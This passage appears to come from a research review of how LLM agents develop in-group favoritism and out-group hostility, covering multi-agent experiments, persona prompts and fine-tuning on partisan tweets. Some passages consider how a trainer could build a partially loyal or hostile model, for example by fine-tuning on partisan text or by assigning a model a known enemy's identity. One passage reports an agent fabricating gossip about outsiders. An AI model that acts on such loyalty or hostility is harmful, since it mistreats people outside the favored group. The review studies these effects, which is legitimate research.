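Here *n* is 1 if the groups favored themselves, 0 if everyone split evenly and −1 if the agent's group favored the other group. The number *d* is a fixed preference for insiders, and *c* is how strongly the agent follows what it has seen. The even-split script gives *d* directly, and half the difference between the results of the two opposite scripts gives *c*. For GPT-4.1-mini, *d* is 1.15 and *c* is about 5.5. For GPT-5.6-terra, *d* is 0.24 and *c* is about 9.0. Any fixed preference for insiders is therefore small compared with the tendency to follow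 what the agent has seen, at least when the agent doesn't see the labels as it makes its final decision.

When the insider was stingy and the outsider generous, the four smallest OpenAI models still favored the insider, while the other eleven models, which are more capable, favored the outsider. The more capable models can evidently track individuals and let a person's record outweigh the group's. When Chen displayed the labels in this test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o moved back toward the insider.

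In-group bias alone may not be enough to build a loyal AI, because a stronger model may drop an insider who treats it badly and reward an outsider who treats it well. A loyal agent would have to stay loyal to the insider in that situation.

### Three models that split evenly

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favoritism in live play. Astra gave each candidate five points in 590 of 592 replies. Without Chen's further work, these results would suggest that the most recent models in the study no longer have the bias.

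The scripted histories show that this is wrong for Astra and Sonnet. After seeing the groups favor their own members, Astra showed 5.61 points of favoritism and Sonnet 5.74, about as much as GPT-4.1-mini. They had split evenly in live play because every agent in a society ran on the same model. The agents all opened with even splits, so they saw only even splits and kept splitting evenly.

Astra's results under two further scripts fit this explanation. Its favoritism was 0.23 when Chen showed it only its own past favoritism, and 4.96 when it saw only the other agents' behavior. Sonnet also gave more weight to what others had done, but the difference was smaller (1.61 and 3.63).

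Opus differed, showing only 0.83 points of favoritism toward its own group even after seeing both groups favor themselves. But it favored outsiders by 3.23 points after seeing its own group do the same, and by 4.02 when the outsider had been generous to it. It copies generosity toward the other group much more readily than favoritism toward its own. Chen calls this a built-in reluctance to favor its own side. The cause is unclear, but it can't just be something Anthropic does to all its models, because Sonnet and Haiku don't share the reluctance.

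An even split in a clean test is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave among agents that have already taken sides. Sonnet and Opus look almost the same in live play, but Sonnet readily picks up favoritism from its surroundings and Opus mostly doesn't. Chen did not test the most capable Claude model, so Opus's resistance may not be typical of the strongest systems.

### Is it conformity?

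Chen concludes that the agents have no group identity in any deep sense. They conform to the behavior they have observed and use labels to extend it to strangers, though in capable models an individual's record can override it. The reversal is good evidence for this, since we would not expect an agent simply attached to the Blue group to favor Gold because the other Blues did.

But conformity can also express identity. People who identify with a group often show it by following the group's customs, including generosity to outsiders. To separate the two, a researcher could write a script in which Blue splits evenly and Gold favors itself, then see which group a Blue agent copies. If it copied Blue much more than Gold, that would show that belonging matters.

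"Conformity" may also cover several different behaviors. In the script where groups favor themselves, insiders were generous to the agent as well as to each other, so an agent that favors them could be following a norm or returning a favor. GPT-5.6-terra's response to the generous outsider (−8.85) was about as strong as its response to a whole group that favored the other side (−9.01), which looks much like repayment. In a later experiment on changing groups, agents that stayed put often gave the support they had received as their reason. But repayment can't explain all of the favoritism. GPT-4.1-mini showed 5.07 points of favoritism after seeing only its own past allocations, which looks more like habit because there was nothing to repay.

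Conformity can't explain the cue effect, because an agent without a history has observed nothing to conform to. Yet most models still favored the labeled insider by about 2 points when giving had a cost. This preference most likely comes from text about groups in their training data. It may matter more than its size suggests, because the label is the only meaningful difference between the two candidates in the first round of live play. If the label influences even a few decisions, those enter the logs and can shape later ones. In the Astra and Sonnet societies, the label had almost no effect on decisions, and no history of favoritism developed.

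*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma et al., 2026) provides further evidence that labels can start a division. The experiments put 9 to 25 agents, running on up to five different openly available models, into games where everyone won or lost together. In one game, agents had to agree on a leader. In the other, they had to vote members out until only a few remained. Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others. Neither game rewarded an agent for siding with its own group.

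The researchers then checked whether agents that came to agree with each other also shared a label. They used a score that is near 0 if blocs of agreement are unrelated to the labels and 1 if they match exactly. Without labels, the score stayed between 0.02 and 0.08. When agents could see which model family each member belonged to, it rose to 0.24–0.53 in the leadership game and 0.55–0.76 in the voting-out game. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that every agent had a false one, the blocs followed the false labels. Blocs also formed around arbitrary color labels, with scores as high as 0.95.

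This qualifies Chen's claim that a label does little by itself, but it doesn't contradict the experiments. An individual agent lost nothing by taking sides in these games, and the agents interacted over many rounds, so a small initial preference had time to grow. The agents were supposed to cooperate, and the labels made them worse at it. Labeled groups needed about 30 percent more rounds on average to reach a decision, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 percent.

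Chen's results also depend on how the prompt describes the task. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the history effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10 in GPT-4.1-mini, the model in the worked example above, and from 2.45 to 0.58 in GPT-4o. Nine stronger models kept an effect of more than 2 points under all four wordings Chen tried, and Chen makes the full claim about history only for those nine.

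The samples are small, at four to eight societies for each combination of model and condition, but this matters less because societies that share a model and a prompt behave very similarly. The 95 percent interval for GPT-5.6-terra's history effect, for example, is 7.41 to 8.09. But a narrow interval shows only that the result would recur with the same prompt, and four wordings of one game are weak evidence of how models treat groups in general. The finding that the direction of favoritism follows the record looks secure, since the even-split and reversed scripts had the expected effect on every model.

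### From favoritism to hostility

Almost all the evidence so far concerns favoritism rather than a wish to harm. In these tasks, the worst that one of Chen's agents can do to an outsider is give it nothing. GPT-5.6-terra does this after ten rounds, but an agent that puts everything into helping its own side would make the same choice whether it disliked outsiders or was indifferent to them. In the voting-out game of Del Giudice and colleagues, agents do act against each other, but the rules require them to remove someone, and the score measures who voted together, not whom they voted against.

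Lee's simulation is more informative here because its agents could criticize or gossip about others but almost never did. They withheld warmth from outsiders without attacking them, the pattern Brewer described in people.

Competition changed this in one model. Lee repeated the simulation with a prompt saying that the groups were competing and that a united group could gain an advantage. Qwen3 then gossiped 7.4 percentage points more when it met outsiders than when it met insiders. In one example, an agent told an outsider that one of the outsider's own allies had been careless with resources, apparently making it up. But the same prompt led three other models to compliment nearly everyone, and they became less biased than before.

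Threat may be a better way, and Brewer also thought it could help turn favoritism into hostility. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) simulated three days in a town of 25 agents with homes, jobs and personalities, randomly divided into Group A and Group B. Throughout the simulation, they inserted statements about the other group into each agent's perceptions and memories. The statements varied in whether the other group threatened the agent's safety and resources (a realistic threat) and whether it threatened the agent's values and traditions (a symbolic threat). They ran each of the four combinations ten times and used another language model to judge which actions were hostile.

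Both threats led to more hostile acts, and the realistic threat had the larger effect. It added an estimated 0.33 to the logarithm of the hourly rate of hostile acts, while the symbolic threat added 0.16. If the analysis counts each threat as present or absent, these are increases of about 39 and 17 percent. When both threats were present, their combined effect was 0.15 less than the sum of the two, so together they added 0.34, or about 40 percent, hardly more than the realistic threat alone. Unscripted friendly contact between the groups was followed by less hostility in the next hour.

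In-group bias seems to be part of how threat led to hostility. The researchers periodically asked a copy of each agent about its attitudes. Agents that had become more biased toward their own group tended to commit more hostile acts afterward, and this bias accounted for nearly all of symbolic threat's effect on hostility. Realistic threat also increased hostility directly. So favoritism and hostility may be harder to separate when agents are threatened than they were in Lee's calmer setting. But the researchers did not manipulate bias, so something else could have raised both bias and hostility.

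Agents in the "no threat" condition read statements denying that the other group was a threat, so the experiment compares threat with reassurance and doesn't show how the town would have behaved with groups but no such statements. A separate test partly fills this gap. Abdurahman and colleagues had the model respond to encounters with members of another group, without any mention of threat, and the responses averaged 1.63 on a hostility scale from 1 to 5. When they artificially strengthened the internal activity that distinguished the model's hostile responses from its peaceful ones, the average rose to 4.44. The model was capable of much more hostility than group membership alone produced.

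The statements about threat were also close to instructions. An agent that repeatedly reads that it feels physically threatened by Group B may just be playing the role it was given. This matters less for partial loyalty than for psychology, since a trainer would be satisfied with an AI that played the role reliably. But when Chen scripted an out-group that excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group, favoritism rose in some models and fell in others.

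The choice of model also limits the result. Abdurahman and colleagues used Mistral Small because it had relatively few safety restrictions. In preliminary tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 either showed no hostility between the groups or refused to produce any. A trainer who wanted hostility from models like those would probably have to weaken that restraint first, even if the prompt described a strong threat.

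## How do fine-tuning and prompting change the bias?

Fine-tuning and prompting can both make the bias much stronger or much weaker. When researchers fine-tuned models on partisan tweets, hostility toward "them" grew more than favoritism toward "us". A one-line prompt that gives a model a political side can increase both hostility and favoritism without training. Only fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, and this difference is important for a trainer.

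### Training on partisan tweets

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned twelve small models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats. The models made a single pass through the tweets, learning only to predict the text, with no reward for taking sides. The researchers then repeated the sentence-completion test.

Every model became more biased. Across all of them, the odds ratio for favoritism rose from 1.86 to 4.61, and the odds ratio for hostility from 1.83 to 6.50. If 10 percent of "we" sentences are negative both before and after, this increase in hostility raises the share of "they" sentences that are negative from 17 percent to 42 percent.

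Positive sentences became rarer for both pronouns, but the favoritism figure rose because the drop was larger for "they". For example, if positive "we" sentences fell from 44 to 38 percent and positive "they" sentences from 30 to 12 percent, the odds ratio would rise from about 1.8 to 4.5, close to the observed change. So the tweets mostly made the models more negative about "them", and Brewer thought in-group attachment might not produce that half of the bias.

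After fine-tuning, "they" also referred to a specific group in some samples, though the prompt named no one. Before fine-tuning, the smallest GPT-2 completed "They are" with a remark about being an agent of change. The copy trained on Republican tweets wrote about "the evil Democrats who have failed America", and the Democratic copy called "them" just as despicable as Trump supporters. These samples are too few to show how often this happened, and the odds ratios measure hostility toward any "they", not toward the rival party specifically.

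### Which sentences did it?

Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on seven versions of the data to find out which part of the tweets was responsible. One version was complete, and the other six left out half or all of the favorable "we" sentences, the hostile "they" sentences, or both.

Leaving out half of either kind made little difference, while leaving out all of one kind reduced the bias further. Leaving out both kinds entirely returned the bias to roughly the level of the original GPT-2 or below and almost eliminated favoritism. This is good evidence that the content of the tweets caused the bias, since the last model was also trained on partisan tweets but did not become more biased. The small effect of halving suggests that a model can learn the pattern without every hostile example, and that a developer who wants to prevent this would have to filter quite thoroughly.

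However, the filter caught only sentences containing a word such as "we" or "they", so a tweet that attacked an opponent by name could stay in the training data. That may be why, in Hu and colleagues' preprint, the Republican model's "they" sentences still became slightly more negative after the researchers had removed all the hostile "they" sentences from that data.

Devitt's *AI Mirrors Human Bias* quotes one of the researchers as saying that removing in-group solidarity from the training data also reduced out-group hostility. If so, the two halves of the bias are connected, as Sumner believed. But hostility here is measured by comparing "they" sentences with "we" sentences, so it can fall without any change in how the model writes about "them". For example, if 40 percent of "they" sentences and 10 percent of "we" sentences are negative, the odds ratio is 6. If removing praise for "us"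 raises the share of negative "we" sentences to 15 percent, the odds ratio drops to 3.8. The result would be more convincing if the share of negative "they" sentences itself fell.

The largest of these models has 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which is tiny by current standards, and none had the safety training that chatbots now get. The experiment still shows that ordinary partisan writing, without any instruction to be hostile, is enough to create hostility, and that the composition of that writing affects the result. It can't show how many examples a modern assistant would need, or whether the assistant would act on what it had learned. A more capable model might learn something narrower, such as how to write a partisan tweet when the prompt looks like Twitter, and otherwise behave as before.

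### Does instruction tuning remove the hostility?

Hu and colleagues compared three families of base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same size. Overall, the tuned versions showed significantly less hostility but not significantly less favoritism. The preprint's results for individual models make the finding look less general. The table gives the odds ratios.

| Base model → tuned version | Favoritism, base | Favoritism, tuned | Hostility, base | Hostility, tuned |
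|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM → BLOOMZ, 560 million parameters | 1.60 | 1.02 | 1.58 | 1.13 |
| BLOOM → BLOOMZ, 1.1 billion | 1.58 | 1.82 | 2.07 | 1.42 |
| BLOOM → BLOOMZ, 1.7 billion | 2.54 | 1.70 | 2.76 | 1.13 |
| BLOOM → BLOOMZ, 3 billion | 1.82 | 1.73 | 2.08 | 1.15 |
| OPT → OPT-IML, 1.3 billion | 1.80 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| OPT → OPT-IML, 30 billion | 1.93 | 2.52 | 1.87 | 2.57 |
| Pythia → Dolly 2.0, about 3 billion | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.83 | 2.69 |
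| Pythia → Dolly 2.0, about 7 billion | 1.96 | 1.80 | 2.10 | 1.70 |
| Pythia → Dolly 2.0, 12 billion | 1.97 | 1.96 | 2.17 | 1.91 |

Hostility fell in all four BLOOM pairs, usually by a lot. In the other five pairs, it hardly changed on average, falling slightly in three and rising clearly in two. The overall result therefore depends mainly on BLOOMZ and may be specific to how its developers tuned it.

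Gemma-7B, which was not part of this comparison, showed the opposite pattern. Its favoritism vanished after instruction tuning (from 1.52 to 0.94), but its hostility stayed very high (8.42 and 8.66). Adding a random sentence from the web as context did sharply reduce the tuned model's hostility.

That sensitivity also complicates Hu and colleagues' finding that preference-tuned models, which developers train toward the answers people rate more highly, showed less favoritism and less hostility than their base models. The preference-tuned models received the prompt with the random context, while the base models received only the two opening words. The context alone can change the results, since it lowered both biases in one model that could handle both prompts and raised both in another.

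Results for the newer Chinese models are also mixed. Liu and colleagues found that tuning reduced bias in sentiment more than in toxicity, so tuned models may sound less negative about "them" without being equally polite about both groups.

### Giving a model a side

A prompt can also place a model in a group. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, had five models write "we" and "they" sentences, first with no persona and then after telling them to consider themselves liberal or conservative in the context of US politics. GPT-4.1 rated each sentence from 0 to 100 for how strongly it favored "us" or disparaged "them". These are the average hostility scores for four of the models:

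| Model | No persona | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.2 | 68.6 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 76.8 |
| Grok-3.0 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 63.6 | 91.4 | 94.7 |

The liberal and conservative personas both raised out-group hostility in all four models, and the conservative persona raised it more. In-group favoritism could rise just as steeply. In Llama-3.1, it rose from 53.1 to 92.2 with the liberal persona and to 76.3 with the conservative one.

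The scores without a persona are probably too high. Prama and colleagues found that the words most closely associated with "they" in those sentences included "lovely", "gorgeous" and "dancing", which makes an average hostility score of around 60 out of 100 hard to explain. GPT-4.1's ratings also differed from human ratings by 12.6 points on average. The increases are more informative than the starting levels, and most of them are large.

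With either a liberal or a conservative persona, the words near "they" became "hypocritical" and "intolerant", and five of the ten closest words were the same for both personas. Prama and colleagues also measured how far each pronoun's typical context moved. For "they", the context moved 0.58 from the no-persona version with one persona and 0.59 with the other, but the two personas' contexts were only 0.13 apart. For "we", the two personas' contexts were 0.21 apart. The models seem to write about political opponents in a fairly general way, whichever persona they are given.

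A general template of this kind would help someone who wants to turn a model against a chosen target. But the evidence covers only the two sides of American politics, which accuse each other of much the same things, so a principal with an obscure rival might not get the same effect from one line.

Prama and colleagues also tested whether naming the opponent matters by keeping the personas and asking for "they" sentences specifically about the other party. Hostility rose by 9.1 percent on average for liberal personas and 7.7 percent for conservative ones. It rose by about 22 percent in DeepSeek-3.1 but by less than 5 percent in GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1. Llama's hostility was already close to the maximum, but GPT-4.1's liberal persona had plenty of room for an increase. Apparently, a model given a familiar political identity expresses most of its hostility to the usual opponent even when the prompt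 doesn't name that opponent.

Prama and colleagues found much less bias in OLMoE, an open model whose hostility score was 12.7 without a persona and only 22.1 with the conservative one. They attribute this to its training data, which they describe as free of social media. That explanation fits the tweet experiment, but OLMoE is also much smaller than the other models and may be worse at playing a character.

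### Rejecting a view or disliking a group?

Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, tried to measure the two halves of the bias separately. They told GPT-4o that it was a Republican or a Democrat and added a sentence about what it believed government should do. They then asked how far it agreed with six conservative and six liberal statements, on a scale from −3 to 3. They repeated each statement 100 times. Their formulas compare the answers with those GPT-4o gave without an identity:

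in-group bias = agreement with own side's statements, with identity − without identity

out-group bias = agreement with other side's statements, with identity − without identity

With a Republican persona, GPT-4o had an in-group bias of 2.43 and an out-group bias of −2.97. With a Democratic persona, the figures were 0.41 and −1.02. Dong and colleagues conclude that out-group bias is at least as strong as in-group bias.

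"At least" overstates it, because GPT-4o already leaned liberal. Its agreement with the liberal statements started at 2.43 out of 3, so adopting a Democratic identity could add at most 0.57. Its agreement with the conservative statements had more room to change. The next table shows each change as a share of the largest change the scale allowed.

| Identity | Own side's statements | Share of possible change | Other side's statements | Share of possible change |
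|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | −1.53 → 0.90 | 54% | 2.43 → −0.54 | 55% |
| Democrat | 2.43 → 2.84 | 72% | −1.53 → −2.54 | 69% |

The two halves are almost exactly equal, as one would expect if they weren't separate. Someone who thinks abortion should always be illegal will usually reject liberal positions too, without necessarily disliking liberals. A model that plays a Republican and disagrees with Democratic policies is playing the role accurately, and may be no more hostile than before. The effects were also much smaller when Dong and colleagues gave the model only the party label or only the description of beliefs, so the result depends partly on telling the model what to think.

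Their test on gender comes closer to measuring hostility, because it uses disparaging statements, such as that women are too easily offended or that most men sexually harass women once they have power over them. GPT-4o rejected such statements on average, whichever identity it had. But when it played a man, it was about half a point less opposed to the statements against women (its score moved from −2.58 to −2.08), and when it played a woman, it was about half a point less opposed to those against men (−1.06 to −0.54).

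Favoritism was less consistent. When given a male identity, GPT-4o rejected insults against men more firmly, but when given a female identity, it rejected insults against women slightly less firmly. So giving a model an identity can weaken its objection to hostility without making it more protective of its own group. Even when its objection weakened, GPT-4o disagreed with the hostile statements.

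Giving GPT-4o a Republican identity also changed its answers about gender. The gap between its treatment of men and women shrank from 1.52 points to 0.93, although the prompt was only about politics. An identity brings associated attitudes with it, including some that the prompt's writer didn't choose.

### Whose feelings count, and whose answers?

Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, looked for a subtler effect. They gave each of four models a persona with a race, nationality or religion. The model then read about something that had happened to a person from the same group or a different one, and estimated how strong that person's emotion had been. They used the same 6,050 real events for every combination of groups, so a fair model should give the same answers for each combination.

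Llama-3.1-8B rated the emotions of its persona's own group higher than those of other groups, by 2.11 standard deviations of the ratings, averaged across pairs of groups. The gap was 1.20 in Qwen-2-7B and 0.77 in Mistral-7B, but only 0.13 in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. The strongest result therefore comes from a fairly weak model, though a single comparison between two sizes of Llama doesn't establish that larger models lack this bias.

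The wording of the persona strongly affected the bias. For nationality, Llama-3.1-8B's gap in the default version works out to about 29 points on a 0-to-100 scale. One stricter prompt, which pressed the model to stay in character, widened it to about 74. The average rating across all pairs of nationalities fell from 44 to 21. Nearly all of those pairs were out-group pairs, so the model rated foreigners as feeling much less than before.

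This resembles the indifference that Brewer described, not a desire to hurt someone, although indifference could also make harm easier. A Palestinian persona gave the lowest rating when judging an Israeli's emotions, and Ukrainian personas gave similarly low ratings to Russians. The model had apparently learned from its training text which outsiders were enemies. A trainer whose target already has a well-known enemy could exploit this by giving the model that enemy's identity.

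Favoritism can also affect what a model accepts as true. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, gave agents personas and had them answer questions with known answers. An agent then saw the answers of two other agents, one with a persona similar to its own and one with a dissimilar persona, and answered again. The researchers measured favoritism like this:

tribe coefficient = rate of adopting the similar agent's wrong answer − rate of adopting the dissimilar agent's wrong answer

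The coefficient covers only questions that the agent had answered correctly on its own. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4o's coefficient rose from 4.3 percentage points when the other two agents' personas were close together to 20.8 when they were as far apart as possible.

In that most extreme case, GPT-4o got 53 percent of the questions right when both other agents were wrong, 58 percent when the dissimilar agent was right, and 87 percent when the similar agent was right. When the personas were close together, its accuracy was nearly the same whichever agent was right (72 and 73 percent).

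It is less clear whether this is loyalty to a group, since the experiment had no groups, only degrees of resemblance. In the most extreme case, the similar agent was almost a copy of the agent making the decision. In the experiments by Deschrijver and Ramsey, people also favored strangers who merely resembled them. In one example prompt, the agent is a software engineer who values evidence, the similar agent is a data scientist and the dissimilar one is an artist who trusts intuition. The agent might believe the data scientist because it judges the data scientist to be more competent. This effect should partly cancel out across many different personas, but perhaps not completely.

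The effect was also much smaller when GPT-4o heard from only one other agent. It adopted a wrong answer 38.3 percent of the time from a similar agent and 30.8 percent of the time from a dissimilar one. Most of these errors reflect a general tendency to give in to other agents, which similarity increases slightly. The favoritism is stronger when the model has to choose between an insider and an outsider, as it was in Chen's experiments when agents had to give all their points away.

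GPT-4o showed the most favoritism in the subjects where it was least accurate (the correlation between accuracy and favoritism across 57 subjects was −0.70). Lei and colleagues also required the agents to answer without writing out any reasoning. Models may therefore rely on resemblance mainly when they don't know the answer, and a stronger model that reasons before answering might rely on it less.

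### Does the change outlast the prompt?

In Lei and colleagues' experiment, hiding the other agents' personas nearly eliminated favoritism. Telling the models not to let similarity affect judgments of fact also reduced it considerably, and worked better than two more elaborate procedures. A model's bias toward people who resemble its persona therefore depends on what is in its context. This must also be true of the political identities Dong and colleagues assigned, since the prompt changed no weights and they restarted the session for every answer.

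Prama and colleagues found that training reduced bias much more than prompting did. Putting one to three examples of the desired behavior in the prompt typically lowered bias scores by less than 20 percent. For training, they built a set of 3,000 biased sentences, each with a slanted moral judgment and a neutral one. They fine-tuned models to produce the neutral judgment, and also used direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred answer more likely and a rejected answer less likely.

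Using both methods together, without a persona, lowered the favoritism score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama from 64.1 to 22.6 and its hostility score from 75.4 to 18.4. Hostility fell more than favoritism in this model, but less in GPT-2 and Gemma-2. Prama and colleagues summarize the result as a reduction of up to 69 percent in sentiment divergence. Their detailed results show larger changes on some measures. For example, the difference in average happiness between "we" and "they" sentences fell by about 90 percent.

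These scores probably overstate how well the method works, because GPT-4.1 helped write the training material and also graded the results. A model that had learned to imitate GPT-4.1's idea of neutrality would score well. Still, the method changed the weights, and the effect partly persisted when the researchers brought the personas back. The table shows hostility scores.

| Model | No persona, before | Conservative persona, before | No persona, after | Conservative persona, after |
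|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 7 billion parameters | 75.4 | 95.6 | 18.4 | 35.5 |
| GPT-2 | 65.7 | 70.1 | 24.7 | 32.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 56.7 | 85.7 | 27.3 | 29.9 |

After training, the conservative persona had almost no effect in Gemma-2, but in Llama it still added 17 points, compared with 20 before training, and almost doubled the score. So training can make a model much less hostile, but a prompt may still raise its hostility again.

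A trainer who wants partial loyalty has the opposite aim, and could use both prompting and fine-tuning. Persona prompts raise favoritism and hostility quickly, but anyone who can edit the prompt can remove the persona or assign a different side. Fine-tuning on partisan text mainly adds hostility, and the change stays in the weights, though later training can reverse it. For example, the BLOOMZ models showed little hostility after instruction tuning, but one pass through partisan tweets increased it considerably.

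## Whom does a model treat as "us", and does the attachment last?

In the experiments so far, models sided with whichever group their prompt named, such as Kappa or Blue. To make a model's "us" always include the principal, a trainer would have to choose the group and then keep the model attached to it.

AI is the only group a model might plausibly belong to without being assigned to it. Attachment to that group would be inconvenient for most trainers, because the principal they want the model to be loyal to is presumably human.

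### AI against human

The evidence on whether models side with AI against people is mixed. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, agents treated a group described as human fairly, but this depended on the agents believing the description.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, measured whose mistakes a model will copy. They gave twelve open-weight models (models that anyone can download) multiple-choice questions from nine tasks, and kept only the questions that a model got right on its own. The model then saw each question again, along with the answers of seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong answer. One sentence in the prompt told the model which group it belonged to, and a label beside each answer gave that participant's group. The measure was

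conformity rate = trials in which the model switched to the majority's wrong answer ÷ all valid trials

When the prompt mentioned no groups, the rate was 13.3 percent. With groups, it depended on who made up the majority:

| Groups in the prompt | Majority from the model's group | Majority from the other group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 |
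| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 |

Soffer and colleagues report that in-group favoritism was strongest toward other AIs. The first column of numbers supports this, but the lead over a meaningless color is only one percentage point. In the last column, the boundary between AIs and humans is the weakest of the three, because models hardly discounted human majorities (11.8 percent is not significantly below 13.3). If models treated AIs as "us" and humans as "them", we would expect that gap to be the widest.

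Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to take human input seriously may protect human majorities from the discount. Or the models may assume that unlabeled participants are human, which would make a human majority the same as the baseline. Some of the extra trust in AIs may also be sensible, since many of the questions come from exams and a model could reasonably expect an AI to do better on them than a random person in a study. But that can't explain the effect of the colors.

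More worryingly, replacing one of the seven participants with someone from the other group who gave the correct answer made models more likely to follow their own group's wrong majority. The average rate across the three groupings rose from 16.7 to 21.4 percent. A lone human who corrects a group of AIs might therefore make a model more likely to side with the AIs, although the increase was smallest for the AI and human grouping.

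Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects. The rate without groups fell to 6.7 percent, and the average rates for in-group and out-group majorities (8.1 and 5.6 percent) no longer differed significantly from it. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and came from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Leading models now usually reason before they answer, so the bias is probably weaker in the systems a well-funded trainer would use.

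Models can also rate human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms and then rely on the algorithms. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models from mid-2024 or earlier to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks. On a scale from 1 to 100, every model's average rating was 5 to 31 points higher for the human. Ratings for the algorithm were even lower when the prompt described it as an LLM agent.

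Bo and colleagues then showed the models ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, with the true outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor had been right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. Each was the better one in half of the trials, yet the models bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks. For predicting student performance, they chose it about 70 percent of the time. This could be a learned belief that algorithms predict better than experts do, which is a common theme in writing on the subject, and wouldn't require any fellow feeling. (Favoring AI as a topic is different again, as when the models tested by Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, overestimated the salaries of AI jobs.)

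### A taste for machine-written text

The best-known evidence that AIs favor each other concerns writing style. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, then had five models describe the same items. These models then chose between a human's description and a model's, seeing each pair in both orders. They weren't told who had written each description.

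When GPT-4 had written the AI version, the models chose it 89 percent of the time for products, 78 percent for papers and 70 percent for films, while the human raters chose it 36, 61 and 58 percent of the time. The human ratings matter because models might simply write better descriptions, in which case people should prefer them too. But these ratings come from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, and humans and models showed practically no difference on film summaries by GPT-3.5.

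Laurito and colleagues call this an implicit bias against humans. It could harm people who write their own advertisements, but it is a poor basis for an in-group, because a person who has a chatbot write the advertisement also benefits.

The bias also doesn't seem to be loyalty to the model's own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the public data to see whether each model had an extra preference for its own text. The analysis fits the results to

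share choosing the AI text = average + appeal of the writer + leaning of the chooser + own-model premium

The last term applies only when the writer and the chooser are the same model. For products, models chose their own text 78.8 percent of the time and other models' text 77.5 percent of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the premium was 1.9 percentage points. To test whether this was chance, Żatuchin shuffled which model counted as the "self" for each writer in all 120 possible ways, and 17 gave a premium at least as large. The test had a 97 percent chance of detecting a true premium of five points, so a large one is unlikely. A small one is still possible, and the premium for films was higher, at 5.4 points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the question, but anyone can check the analysis against the public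 data.

These five models are all from 2024 or earlier, and some other studies do find that models prefer their own output. According to Żatuchin, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports such a bias, with its strength varying between models.

For newer models, the labeled source seems to matter more than the actual source. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each pick 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. The models then rated each other's selections from 1 to 7. Because they all chose from the same list, writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection. Without labels, the models showed no general preference for their own selections after the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness.

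Chae and colleagues then labeled the selections either "your own selection" or "another language model", and made the label false half the time. Selections labeled as the model's own scored an average of 4.92 when the model had made them and 4.91 when it hadn't. With the other label, the averages were 4.50 and 4.48. Compared with unlabeled selections, the "own" label raised scores and the "another language model" label lowered them. So models treated another language model as an insider when Soffer and colleagues contrasted it with humans, but as an outsider when the contrast was with the model itself.

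In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models played a game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot. Telling a model that it was playing against itself often changed how much it contributed, but the direction depended on the prompt. In one study, most models contributed less when told they were playing against themselves if the prompt gave them a collective aim, and more if it gave them a selfish one. Whom a model treats as "us" appears to depend mostly on how the prompt defines the groups.

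### How agents respond to mistreatment

Even if a trainer chooses the group, the attachment still has to last. Chen tested this by extending the point-sharing experiments, in which favoritism mostly followed the behavior that agents had observed. After ten real rounds, Chen wrote several different versions of the next five rounds and added each version to the agent's log. The agent then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly it identified with each group, which gives

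identification = rating of own group − rating of other group

In one version, two named members of the agent's own group targeted it while the rest went along. Identification, scored from −6 to 6, dropped by 3 to 9 points and became negative in all 15 OpenAI models. In 12 of these models, agents also gave much less to members of their own group who had taken no direct part. They kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points for themselves instead of giving more to the other group.

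What the group did next made a difference. Chen compared doing nothing with an apology from the two offenders, a return of the stolen points, and a public reprimand of the offenders by the rest of the group. This is how strongly agents in four of the models identified with their group 15 rounds later:

| Model | Nothing | Apology | Points returned | Public reprimand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −2.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
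| GPT-5.6-terra | −1.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −0.9 |

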